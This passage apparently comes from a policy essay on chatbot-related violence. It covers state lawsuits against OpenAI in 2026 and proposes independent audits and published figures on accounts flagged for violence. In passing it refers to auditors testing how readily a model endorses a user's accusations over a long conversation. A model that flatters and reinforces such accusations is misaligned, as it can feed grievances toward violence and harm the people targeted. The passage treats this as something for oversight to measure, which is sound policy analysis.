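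State governments can also sue. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for allegedly marketing ChatGPT as safe while failing to warn users of its dangers, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. In October eight more states filed coordinated suits, which *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares to earlier claims against Meta. A state that alleges deceptive marketing generally doesn't have to link the deception to a particular attack, so these suits avoid much of the causation problem. Florida also accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters, and that claim does raise the problem.

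Audits and requirements to publish data look like the best first steps, because they are useful whether or not chatbots increase violence. Independent auditors could test how readily a model endorses accusations over a long conversation, and could study stored chats under strict privacy rules. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms to pay for yearly audits and to share data with approved researchers.

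Developers could also publish how many accounts they flag for violence, how many they report to police, and how often police find a real plan. These figures would help show whether OpenAI's old threshold was too high, or its new one too low. Regulators would need to set a common method, or the company that looked hardest for dangerous users would appear to have the most.
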